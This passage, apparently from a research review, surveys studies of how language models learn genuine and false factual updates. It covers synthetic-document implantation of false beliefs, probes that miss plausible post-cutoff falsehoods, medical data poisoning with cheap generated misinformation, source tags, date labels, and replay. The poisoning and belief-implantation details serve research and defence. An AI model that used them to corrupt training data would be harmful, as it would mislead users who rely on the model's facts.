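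In most classes, the trained models used the false facts in these indirect tasks and kept to them under pressure. The egregious facts were the exception. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Stating a false fact in the prompt also led models to apply it, but they often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that edits weights directly, failed to produce a consistent belief.

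Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They tried four ways of extending its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently reduced its acceptance of the false facts. The model's reasoning sometimes included the usual advice of 350°F, but its answer was still the implanted 450°F. Newer models may reason better about such conflicts, but extra reasoning at the time of the question is not a dependable way to undo a false update.

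The researchers also tested whether the models' activations showed that the implanted facts were false. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted falsehoods as true, except the most egregious. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate them. These probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed every one dated after the cutoff and three of the five recent events from before it. The probes therefore worked worst on plausible recent news, the most likely kind of false update.

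### Plausibility and events after the cutoff

Models typically adopted a false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The estimate is coarse because the researchers tried only 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. More documents helped with egregious facts. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. The variety of the documents mattered more, at least for whether a model applied the fact in indirect tasks.

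The best predictor of success was how much probability the model gave the false answer before training, which Slocum and colleagues measured using multiple-choice questions with true and false options. It accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation in success on most tests ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. The study used only 24 facts, so much of the relationship could come from the difference between the absurd claims and the rest.

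This kind of resistance helps against absurd claims but gives little protection against false news, because a model's training text usually contains nothing that contradicts an invented event from after its cutoff. The real changes that a model has yet to learn also happen after the cutoff. Mansouri's appointment was plausible because her party had won the election, but a false report naming another senior member of the party would have been plausible too. Both claims have a similar prior probability in the Bayesian calculation, so only the evidence for each report can distinguish them.

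A model can favour a falsehood even before it is trained on it. For the after-cutoff class, the researchers chose real events that were newsworthy and often surprising, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, and in the false versions these events had not happened. When the original model answered questions about them, it already leaned towards the false versions, so the high scores after training are not all the result of that training. The original model also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on these events, compared with a fifth after training, and the scores leave out refusals.

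These false facts are therefore unusual false updates, because many of them deny that a real change took place. They show that a model readily accepts text that agrees with its outdated knowledge. They are weaker evidence of whether it would accept an invented event as surprising as Assad's fall. They also show that filtering training text by the probability the model assigns to it is risky. Such a filter would block the false law of gravity, but it could also block true reports of Assad's fall and admit false reports that he was still in power.

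### Damage to unrelated knowledge

Training on contradictions can also harm unrelated knowledge. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, released in 2019, on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 others. After the model learned the second set without contradictions, its accuracy on the first 2,000 facts was about 93 percent. They then trained it on statements that contradicted facts from the second set but did not mention the first 2,000, and tested it on the first 2,000 again.

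| Contradicting facts | Contradicting facts learned | Accuracy on the 2,000 unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 18% |

Contradictions took about twice as many passes through the data to learn, which might explain some of the damage. But the researchers found the same collapse when they used identical settings for both kinds of update and trained only a small set of added weights. Two larger models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, showed the same tendency. Limiting the changes to the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new statements helped when there were 10 contradictions, preserving 60 percent accuracy on unrelated facts, but preserved only 20 percent when there were 1,000.

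The results for 10 and 100 contradictions are harder to interpret because the researchers did not run matching tests with 10 or 100 facts that contradicted nothing. Training a small model on ten sentences until it has memorized them perfectly might do considerable damage regardless of their content.

The contradictions were undated false statements from the CounterFact editing test, so the design does not separate genuine changes from false updates. A true change that contradicts the old fact without a date or other context would presumably do the same damage. Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping both the old and new values with their context, as people do when they remember that Pluto used to count as a planet. A dated sentence about Mansouri's appointment is compatible with Akhannouch having held the office before her, so it might do less harm than a bare replacement, but the researchers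 did not test this.

They built a detector that sorts statements into familiar, new and contradictory. A version that used the activations and gradients each statement produces in the model was right 94.7 percent of the time with an ordinary pretrained GPT-2. A version that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98.3 percent. The task was probably easier than it would be on real text, because the new statements were about invented people and places, such as the "Floating Academia of Zephyria". The detector also can't tell which contradictory statements are true, so it would flag the sentences about both Mansouri and Lyon. It could still help people choose which claims to check before training.

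More recent work suggests that such a severe collapse is avoidable. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each, using 10,000 synthetic documents per copy. The copies scored within the margin of error of the original model on three general benchmarks, but they became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the nonexistent Ondari River. This side effect is worrying for a model that has to judge new claims, and the general benchmarks did not detect it.

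### New facts that spread into unrelated answers

A newly learned fact can also appear in answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They used Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts ranging from simple true statements through falsehoods to scrambled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. The researchers trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 successive batches of other training data.

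One text described vermilion as the colour most associated with joy. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming and measure it with the score

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid T)}\right]$$

where $w$ is the keyword and $T$ is an unrelated prompt on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". A score of 10 means that the keyword became ten times as probable on average.

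The best predictor of priming was the probability a model assigned to the keyword in its original text before training. Priming was clear when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and very slight when it was higher. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. The relationship was much weaker when a model only read the text in a prompt, which is one advantage of retrieval over training.

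Surprise predicts priming, and genuine changes can be as surprising as false updates. If the pattern extends to genuine changes, a model that learns of Mansouri's appointment might start naming her as the holder of other offices. Sun and colleagues did not test changes of officeholder. Their true texts state ordinary facts that were already true, so the experiment can't show whether genuine changes cause priming.

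The researchers found two ways to reduce priming. The first is to rewrite a text, adding intermediate statements that make the surprising word easier to predict. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in Gemma and Llama. The second is to discard the largest 8 percent of the changes to the weights, which lowered the score by a median of 96 percent in PaLM 2. In both cases the models still learned the original text. The researchers don't know why discarding the largest changes works, or what causes priming.

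Both remedies limit the side effects of learning a claim, but neither checks whether the claim is true. A good news report may already provide the intermediate statements by describing the election and the king's role before naming the new prime minister, but a carefully written hoax could provide them too.

### Small amounts of medical misinformation

The experiments above all concentrated the training on a few false claims. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They report, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with vaccine misinformation. A language model wrote the 2,000 articles of misinformation for five dollars. The trained model produced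 4.8 percent more harmful content, but its scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

The false shares in Alber's experiment and *Layer of Truth* measure different things, so comparing them directly makes Alber's result look far more alarming than the finding in *Layer of Truth* that a false share of 10 percent had little effect. Alber's misinformation was a tiny part of all the text, but it must have been a much larger share of the text about vaccines. The number of documents is more comparable with Slocum's work, where teaching a model a single false fact took 2,000 documents at the low end. Alber's attack also increased harmful statements by a fairly small amount and didn't completely replace what the model had learned about vaccines.

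Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks a model's medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful content. Its precision was 81.3 percent, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so almost one in five of the statements it flagged were not harmful.

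The check applies to what the model writes, but a developer could use the same idea on incoming training text. In either case, the graph can go out of date. If regulators approve an existing drug for a new disease, a true statement about the new use has no match in an old graph and looks the same as an invented treatment. Someone still has to tell genuine changes from false ones when updating the graph. Using a graph may still be worthwhile, because people can inspect and date its entries much more easily than a model's weights.

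### The missing comparison with genuine changes

These experiments measure how often a model accepts false updates, but not how often it accepts genuine changes after the same amount of training. Both rates are needed to score how well the model separates the two. If a model accepts 60 percent of false updates, accepting 60 percent of genuine changes would show no separation, while accepting 95 percent would show some.

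Results from other studies can't fill the gap. In Li and Goyal's KUP benchmark, ordinary continual pretraining rarely led models to choose a new value, even though the changes were plausible. But KUP used only five articles per change, while *Layer of Truth* used dozens of passages per fact and Slocum's experiments used thousands of documents. The amount of text could easily explain the difference in results.

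Some of the studies also trained models on true statements, but for other purposes. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts so that their probes could not succeed just by recognising synthetic text. Sutradhar and Roger wrote a true counterpart for each of their roughly 10,000 false facts, and trained on some of the true ones so that models would not learn to treat the special marker around a fact as a sign that it was false. Neither study measured whether a model accepts a genuine change more easily than a false one.

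The false text was also unrealistically consistent in most of these experiments. Slocum's synthetic documents all supported the same claim, whereas people would soon correct a real hoax about France's capital. *Layer of Truth* mixed true and false passages but used the same range of styles for both, so a model had little besides the frequency of each answer to help it tell which was true. A model that accepts a falsehood under these conditions has not necessarily ignored evidence against it.

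A fairer comparison could start from the after-cutoff events that Slocum's team used. One copy of a model would train on documents reporting that Assad's government fell, and another on the same number of documents reporting that it survived. For other events, the false documents would have to report an invented upheaval, so that the false version was not always the one in which nothing changed. If both copies needed about the same number of documents to believe their claims, after allowing for how likely each claim seemed beforehand, then only repetition and plausibility would be affecting what the models learned. If the true version needed fewer, researchers could look for the reason, such as agreement with other recent events in the training text.

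## Whether training teaches a model which sources to trust

A reader will believe news about Morocco's prime minister more readily from the royal palace than from an anonymous forum. In Bayesian terms, the palace's report multiplies the odds of a change by a larger factor. Next-word training has no such factor, but a model might still learn one if some sources in its training text prove more accurate than others. Two early experiments found that fine-tuning can teach a model to favour a reliable source. In a later experiment with a larger open model and more realistic documents, famous names and even explicit warnings made little difference to what the model believed. The most likely reason is that the model had many chances to learn which source was right in the early experiments and none in the later one.

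### Tags with a good or bad record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned an open model with 2.8 billion weights on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases made of random strings. Definitions linked aliases to people, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. Separate questions used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen".

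In the first stage of training, one tag marked reliable definitions and another marked unreliable ones, each for about 1,000 people with five training questions per person. The answers always fitted the person named in a reliable definition and never the person named in an unreliable one. For example, an unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers described someone who lived in the United Kingdom. The definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them through its weights.

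In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, all correct, each with one of the two tags, and included no questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The second stage did not reward this difference, and the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

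The researchers describe the effect, averaged over 20 runs, as "small but significant", and they plot it without giving a number. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for. But on that test, definitions with a new tag did even better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers can't explain why. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the reliable tag came out ahead.

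They also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source, even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions. A model that learned from news in this way would tend to repeat a reliable newspaper's rare mistakes.

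The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and grew with size, so it could be stronger in today's much larger models. But it mostly disappeared unless the person's name came last in the definition. News reports don't follow such a fixed word order, and the researchers leave tests on realistic training data for future work.

### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's weights. If a definition and the questions about it push the weights in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. For $n$ definitions with $k$ questions each, the average similarity is

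$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\bigl(\nabla D_i,\, \nabla Q_{ij}\bigr)$$

where $\nabla D_i$ is the gradient for a definition, $\nabla Q_{ij}$ is the gradient for one of its questions, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The researchers measured this on the second-stage definitions before training on them. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, as the explanation predicts.

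It is less clear why the gradients align. Training on small batches of examples is known to favour weights for which the gradients from different batches point in similar directions, and the effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size. But the model's general accuracy also fell, so the batch-size result doesn't establish the cause.

The second explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources in different places and learns to retrieve mainly from where the reliable ones are. The researchers tested one version of this explanation by training a linear probe on the model's activations as it answered questions. With the usual word order, the probe could not detect which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably doesn't retrieve the source and then use it to judge the definition. If so, a developer who later discovers that a source was bad can't rely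 on the model to discount what it has already learned from that source.

One could also say that the model learned to read the tags as "is" and "is not". The researchers find this interpretation useful but note that it would not have let them predict the result. When they skipped the first stage and used those words as tags, the model absorbed the "is" statements better on direct questions about identity but not on questions about the person's attributes.

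### Two invented news services

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a related experiment with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. They invented 60 chatbots and two news services, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the services, showing which service was right. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

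| Share of cases in which TechNews was right | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model matched the better service far more often than chance, even when that service was wrong a quarter of the time. The 92 percent match rate doesn't mean the model trusted TechNews too much, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.75 and always chooses its most probable answer will choose that answer every time.

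This setup is closer to real news than the random tags are, because the two services disagree about the same subject and other text supports one of them. But the test only required the model to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried to get models to act on the more reliable service's descriptions, with inconclusive early results.

Neither experiment involved a fact that changed. The aliases and chatbots were new to the models, so the correct statements did not replace an established answer. The experiments also measured a source's reliability by its agreement with other training text, so the first source to report a real change could seem unreliable. On the day Mansouri was appointed, the palace's announcement contradicted years of articles about Akhannouch, while a neglected website that still named him agreed with them. A model would have to compare the sources with later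 reports to learn that the palace had reported a real change and the website was out of date.

### Famous names and direct repetition

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in experiments with synthetic documents. They had a language model revise the documents for each false fact in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. These changes did not clearly affect how strongly the trained models believed the false facts.

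Replacing technical language in the documents with everyday language did weaken the model's belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to choose between full accounts of the true and false versions, both written in technical language. But the change often made the documents more generic too, so the cause could be the lost detail rather than a less authoritative tone.

The researchers started with poor documents that were vague about the false claim, sometimes contradicted its background story, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled name placeholders. Belief in the claim rose substantially when they made the documents agree with the background story or repeat the claim more directly, and much less when they made the documents look more realistic.

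In experiments on mathematical problems, Krestnikov also found that a predictable pattern can help false answers. In models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, the correct answer's share of the probability was 5 percentage points above an even split when the wrong answer was chosen at random. It was 7 points below when the model could learn which wrong answer the text would use. A hoax might benefit similarly if its copies all give the same false details, though news is very different from mathematical problems.

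How often a claim appears also matters. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2023 study of word co-occurrence by Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi as evidence that, when claims conflict, models favor the one that appears more often. *Layer of Truth* also found that the share of false passages strongly affected the answers. A model's preference for a good source would therefore have to outweigh differences in repetition, and a hoax can easily be copied more often than an official announcement.

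### Disclaimers and pretending

Slocum and colleagues also tried labelling the false documents as false. One disclaimer stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. A longer one listed which parts were false. Both weakened the models' belief in the most implausible claims, such as the false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on the others. A notice that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" did no better.

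The model could interpret these warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it detected the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. During training, it either did not use this ability or learned the claims despite using it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes a similar gap in models given documents in a prompt. Those models identified untrustworthy sources but still used them in their answers.

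Instructing the model to pretend did prevent belief when the training data consisted of conversations. Each conversation began with a full account of the false facts, a statement that they were false, and an instruction to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed these instructions for testing, the model did not believe the facts. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it. Conversations with only a disclaimer still implanted the more plausible facts, so the conversation format alone wasn't enough to prevent belief.

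Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Another, simpler possibility is that the model had less need to store the claims in its weights, because the instructions already contained the false account and the model could use it to predict the conversations.

Sutradhar and Roger used a similar arrangement for the opposite purpose, to make a model believe facts stated in its prompt. They placed each fact in a marked block before documents that assumed it was true, and trained the model to predict only the documents. The trained model believed marked facts more strongly than the original model believed facts stated in an ordinary prompt. But it gave them up more easily under repeated challenge than a model trained on thousands of documents about one fact. So training can make a model give more weight to a marked statement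 while that statement is in the prompt. The marker worked because the documents after it assumed the marked fact, whether or not the fact was true.

### Why the results can differ

In the tag experiment, about 5,000 questions showed the model which definitions under each tag were right. In Slocum's experiments, every synthetic document supported the false fact, whatever institution it mentioned, so nothing in that training showed that one institution was more accurate than another. Any preference for famous institutions would have to come from earlier training, where their names appear in both accurate reports and hoaxes.

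A name inside a document is also weak evidence of who wrote it, since anyone can invent a quotation from a Stanford professor. By contrast, the tags in the earlier experiment correctly identified the source of every definition. A disclaimer is a clearer signal than a famous name, but training still rewarded the model for predicting the false text that followed, and no other training text showed that the claim was wrong.

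The amount of text may matter as well. A modest preference for credible sources could affect what a model learns from five articles but be undetectable after the 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues normally used. So their result doesn't rule out a source effect in an ordinary update, where most claims appear only a few times.

A model that learned which sources to trust could also learn to trust the wrong ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misconceptions and conspiracy theories can support each other well enough to make their sources look reliable, which is also a weakness of truth discovery.

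### Source labels in pretraining

Developers could make sources easier to learn about by attaching a label, such as a website's name, to each training document. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains what this changes. Without a label, a model has to infer the source $s$ from the text so far, $c$. Its prediction for the next token, $w$, is then an average over the possible sources, weighted by how likely each one is:

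$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid s, c)$$

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with a probability of 0.99 in an encyclopedia and 0.50 on a joke site. If it assigns a probability of 0.80 to a passage coming from the encyclopedia and 0.20 to the joke site, it will give "Paris" a probability of about 0.89. If the passage is labeled as coming from the encyclopedia, it can give 0.99. In principle, labels would let a model learn that a joke site calls Lyon the capital without making "Lyon" more likely elsewhere.

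In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's website name before its text for the first 90 percent of training and left the names out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way reached the same average score on ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 50 percent more text. The final stage without website names was necessary, because a model trained only on text with the names scored 50.3 percent when tested without them, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model.

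Replacing each website's name with a random string worked equally well. This fits the tag experiment, since in both cases the model could have learned the label's meaning entirely from the documents that carried it. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that labels may just help it organise the text, but their results don't show which.

The labels affected later answers. On one test of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7 percent when the prompt named no website, 53.6 percent when it named the anonymous forum 4chan, and 60.9 percent when it named a trivia site. The trivia site may have prompted a more suitable style of answer without making the model judge claims differently. Labelled training raised the score on TruthfulQA, which includes common misconceptions, from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. Selecting better documents or training for longer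 raised it by about as much, and the researchers trained each model only once.

Quality labels seem less useful than web addresses, at least for speeding up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses let a model match ordinary training with 40 percent less text, while educational quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Gao and colleagues got a benefit from more specific topic labels, so the kind of label matters. Educational quality also differs from accuracy, since a well-written textbook can be out of date.

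Training with source labels may make models worse at recognising sources when the labels are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labelled training made it harder for a model to infer hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. The disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts. Putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it might help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) includes this arrangement in its experiments.

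These studies measure training speed, general test scores and control over a model's output. They don't establish whether labels change which of two conflicting claims a model believes. Slocum's experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, because every synthetic document began with a special marker, and the models still believed the false facts when the marker was absent. But the training contained no unmarked documents that contradicted those facts, whereas a real update would contain many pages that call Paris the capital. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that models prefer institutional sources when they read conflicting documents in a prompt, though repetition can reverse this preference.

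The developer also has to control the labels for them to help against deliberate hoaxes. A hoaxer can write a news agency's name at the top of an article but can't easily change the address from which the developer downloaded it. *Steerable by Design* goes further by supplying its labels through a separate part of the model that the text cannot alter. But a correct address only identifies the publisher, and a reputable site can still carry an old article or repeat somebody else's mistake.

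## Giving weight to recent text: dates, training order and replay

A publisher label doesn't show whether an article is out of date. Developers can reduce outdated answers by giving new text more influence, which they can do by training on it last, sampling it more often, marking each text with its date, or favoring newer documents during retrieval.

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) points out that, without extra weight on recent text, which US president a model treats as "current" can depend on how often each president appears in its training text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models generalise worse from past text to later text than the reverse.

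### Writing the date in front of the text

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) proposed putting the year in front of each training text. They trained T5 models to fill in a blanked-out name or date in news sentences from 2010 to 2018. They gave one version only the sentence and another the sentence with a prefix such as "year: 2014". The second version learned the probability of an answer given both the sentence and the year, $P(y \mid x, t)$, instead of $P(y \mid x)$.

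To test the models, they built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. The right answer depends on the year, so "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" should be completed with "Real Madrid" for 2012 and "Juventus" for 2019.

The model without dates tended to average over successive answers and pick whichever was most prominent in the news. It named Theresa May as British prime minister in 2011 and Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York City in 2016. The dated model correctly named David Cameron and Bill de Blasio. The average improvement was much smaller than these examples suggest. In the main model, with 737 million weights, dates raised the score for overlap with the right answer from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100 for the years covered by training, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019 and 2020. Dates did not help the smallest model, and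 they added about two points in the largest, which had 11 billion weights.

No model predicted the changes that came after its training text ended. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it more often gave the right answer when that answer had stayed the same.

Dhingra and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty grew over time, using 86 queries about future years. The queries covered things that change often, such as the host city of a basketball all-star game, and things that change rarely or never, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. An older model fine-tuned only on TempLAMA queries was equally confident about all of them. Both models trained on news from 2010 to 2018 were most uncertain about things that change often and least uncertain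 about things that never change. In the dated model, uncertainty about the rarely and never changing facts stayed almost flat until 2022 and then began to rise.

In a second test, the dated model's confidence in its 2018 answer fell faster over later years for facts that had already changed during the previous decade. Someone with a good estimate of how often each fact changes would behave in roughly the same way. The evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the 86 queries by hand, and because entropy, the measure of confidence here, also depends on how many answers are plausible.

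Dates also reduced the amount of training needed for an update. When the researchers continued training on a mixture of 2019 news and older news, the undated model learned the new material but lost some of the old. The dated model lost very little as long as new articles were no more than about 60 percent of the mixture. With an even mixture, 10,000 further training steps gave the dated model about the same performance as 300,000 steps of retraining.

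A model trained on text labeled with dates can keep Akhannouch as the answer for 2024 while learning Mansouri for late 2026. Dates would also limit the damage from a false update. A model that accepted a 2026 article naming Lyon as France's capital could still give Paris for 2024, though its answer about the present would be wrong. Corrections are harder, because a date prefix makes every contradiction look like a change in the world. From textbooks labeled by year, a model could learn that people had 48 chromosomes in 1950 and 46 in 1960. It would need text stating that 48 was always wrong to learn that.

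### Training in date order

A developer can train on text in chronological order instead of labelling it with dates, so that the newest text influences the weights last. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 billion weights this way on 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages, and compared it with a model trained on shuffled pages. The ordered model scored lower on general language tests for much of its training but caught up by the end.

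The ordered model had more up-to-date knowledge than the shuffled model on more than 7,000 questions about changing facts, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. The shuffled model did best on older years, and longer training barely changed this. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts have an advantage because they appeared more often. The comparison may overstate the effect of order, because the ordered run covered 2018 to 2025 and the shuffled run only 2020 to 2024, and pages from 2025 still mention who held a post in 2024.

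Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, removed this problem by giving models the same invented facts in different orders. Their main dataset describes 25,000 people between 2000 and 2024. Birthdays and birthplaces stay the same, fields of study change a few times, and employers change more often. Models trained in date order answered well about the most recent years and forgot earlier ones, while models trained on shuffled records answered well about every period.

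The ordered models forgot earlier years even when every record began with its year. Zhao and Zhu explain this by calculating how much a model gains from paying attention to the date. Let $I$ be a person and attribute, such as John's employer, $V$ its value and $Y$ the year. Over any stretch of training, the lowest possible loss without the year exceeds the lowest possible loss with it by

$$\min_{r}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log r(V \mid I)\right] - \min_{p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(V \mid I, Y)\right] = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I)$$

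The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about the value once the person and attribute are known. In date order, neighbouring records might all list Google as John's employer, so the year adds no information. In shuffled order, half the nearby records might list Google and half PepsiCo. Without using the year, a model could then do no better than give each employer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 per answer. Using the year could bring the loss close to zero.

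Training in date order can therefore prevent a model from learning what the date labels mean. Dhingra and colleagues shuffled their dated articles, which may be one reason the labels helped. Real web crawls are less strictly ordered by date than the invented biographies, because each crawl contains many older pages.

Ordered training made the models easier to update when the facts changed again. Zhao and Zhu trained each model on a new value, such as a new employer, until the new value became more probable than the old one. Ordered models needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps than shuffled ones to replace a fact or add a new person. In the largest models, which had 682 million weights, replacing a fact took 49 steps after ordered training and 118 after shuffled training when the text had no dates.

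They could predict the number of steps fairly well from two quantities:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{D_0}{\eta A \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

$D_0$ is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new values, $\lVert g_0 \rVert_1$ is the size of the first gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is a fitted constant. Ordered models often began with about the same gap as shuffled ones, but they closed it about 2.5 times as fast.

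This formula does not depend on whether the new value is true. The "new" values in these tests are just different from the old ones, so the result shows that ordered models are easier to overwrite, and a false update would presumably benefit as much as a genuine change. Birthdays in the biographies never change but employers do, so the biographies could show whether fixed facts are harder to overwrite than changeable ones. The main results don't answer this because they give one step count per model for all replaced facts.

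Zhao and Zhu kept most of both advantages by shuffling the records up to 2020 and putting only the recent ones in date order. Their model answered questions about both past and present well, and needed 16 to 44 percent fewer steps per update than a fully shuffled one. They also briefly trained Gemma 2, an existing model with 9 billion weights, on records arranged in the same way. Its accuracy on undated questions about current values rose from 42 to 98 percent. To learn a change after that, the original Gemma needed about 1.3 times as many steps as the retrained one, and a copy trained on the same records in shuffled order needed 1.8 times as many.

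### How much old text to replay

Training only on new text makes a model forget, so developers have to decide how much old text to replay. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied this at a much larger scale than the earlier snapshot benchmarks. Their dataset provides up to 2.9 trillion training tokens from 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering May 2013 to July 2024. In over 150 experiments, they trained models of 1 and 3 billion weights on subsets of it, one month at a time.

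Li and colleagues compared two settings of $\alpha$, the share of the training text in month $t$ that is new. The earlier months split the rest equally, so each supplies a share of $(1-\alpha)/(t-1)$. Setting $\alpha = 1/t$ gives every month the same weight, so by the hundredth month only 1 percent of the training text is new. With $\alpha = 1/2$, half is still new and each old month supplies about 0.5 percent.

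The table gives results for the larger models. Each number is the average difference in loss from a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better. A difference of 0.1 means perplexity is about 10 percent higher. The test text comes from around the same time as the newest training text, except in the second row.

| Test text | No replay | Half replay | Equal weight for every month |
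|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, newest month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Web pages, earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Wikipedia, changed facts | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged facts | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| NumPy manual | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

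Replaying older text as half of the training data prevented most of the forgetting on general web pages, but made results slightly worse on the newest ones. With a learning rate that declined over the months, this approach roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computing.

Replay slowed learning in subjects that change quickly. PyTorch is a programming library from 2016, so the oldest pages in the collection can't describe it. When every month had equal weight, perplexity on the PyTorch manual was about 13 percent higher than for the model trained on all the months together. Replay improved results on NumPy, an older library, and on mathematics. On Wikipedia, it made changed facts slightly harder to predict and unchanged facts slightly easier, as one would expect if replay reinforces outdated answers as well as facts that are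 still true. A developer could in principle replay more text about stable subjects and less about changing ones, but this again requires estimating how quickly each subject changes.

Li and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether they answered questions correctly or resisted false claims. They removed near-duplicate pages only within each month. Removing them across months might have deleted an updated page in which only a few facts had changed, such as the name of an officeholder.

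A developer may get some replay without planning it. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using only web crawls from after each model's cutoff. Only 30 to 40 percent of the URLs in these crawls were new, and the rest had been crawled before. Five of the six models improved on questions about news from after the cutoff, and five improved on questions about earlier news, which the researchers attribute mainly to the revisited pages.

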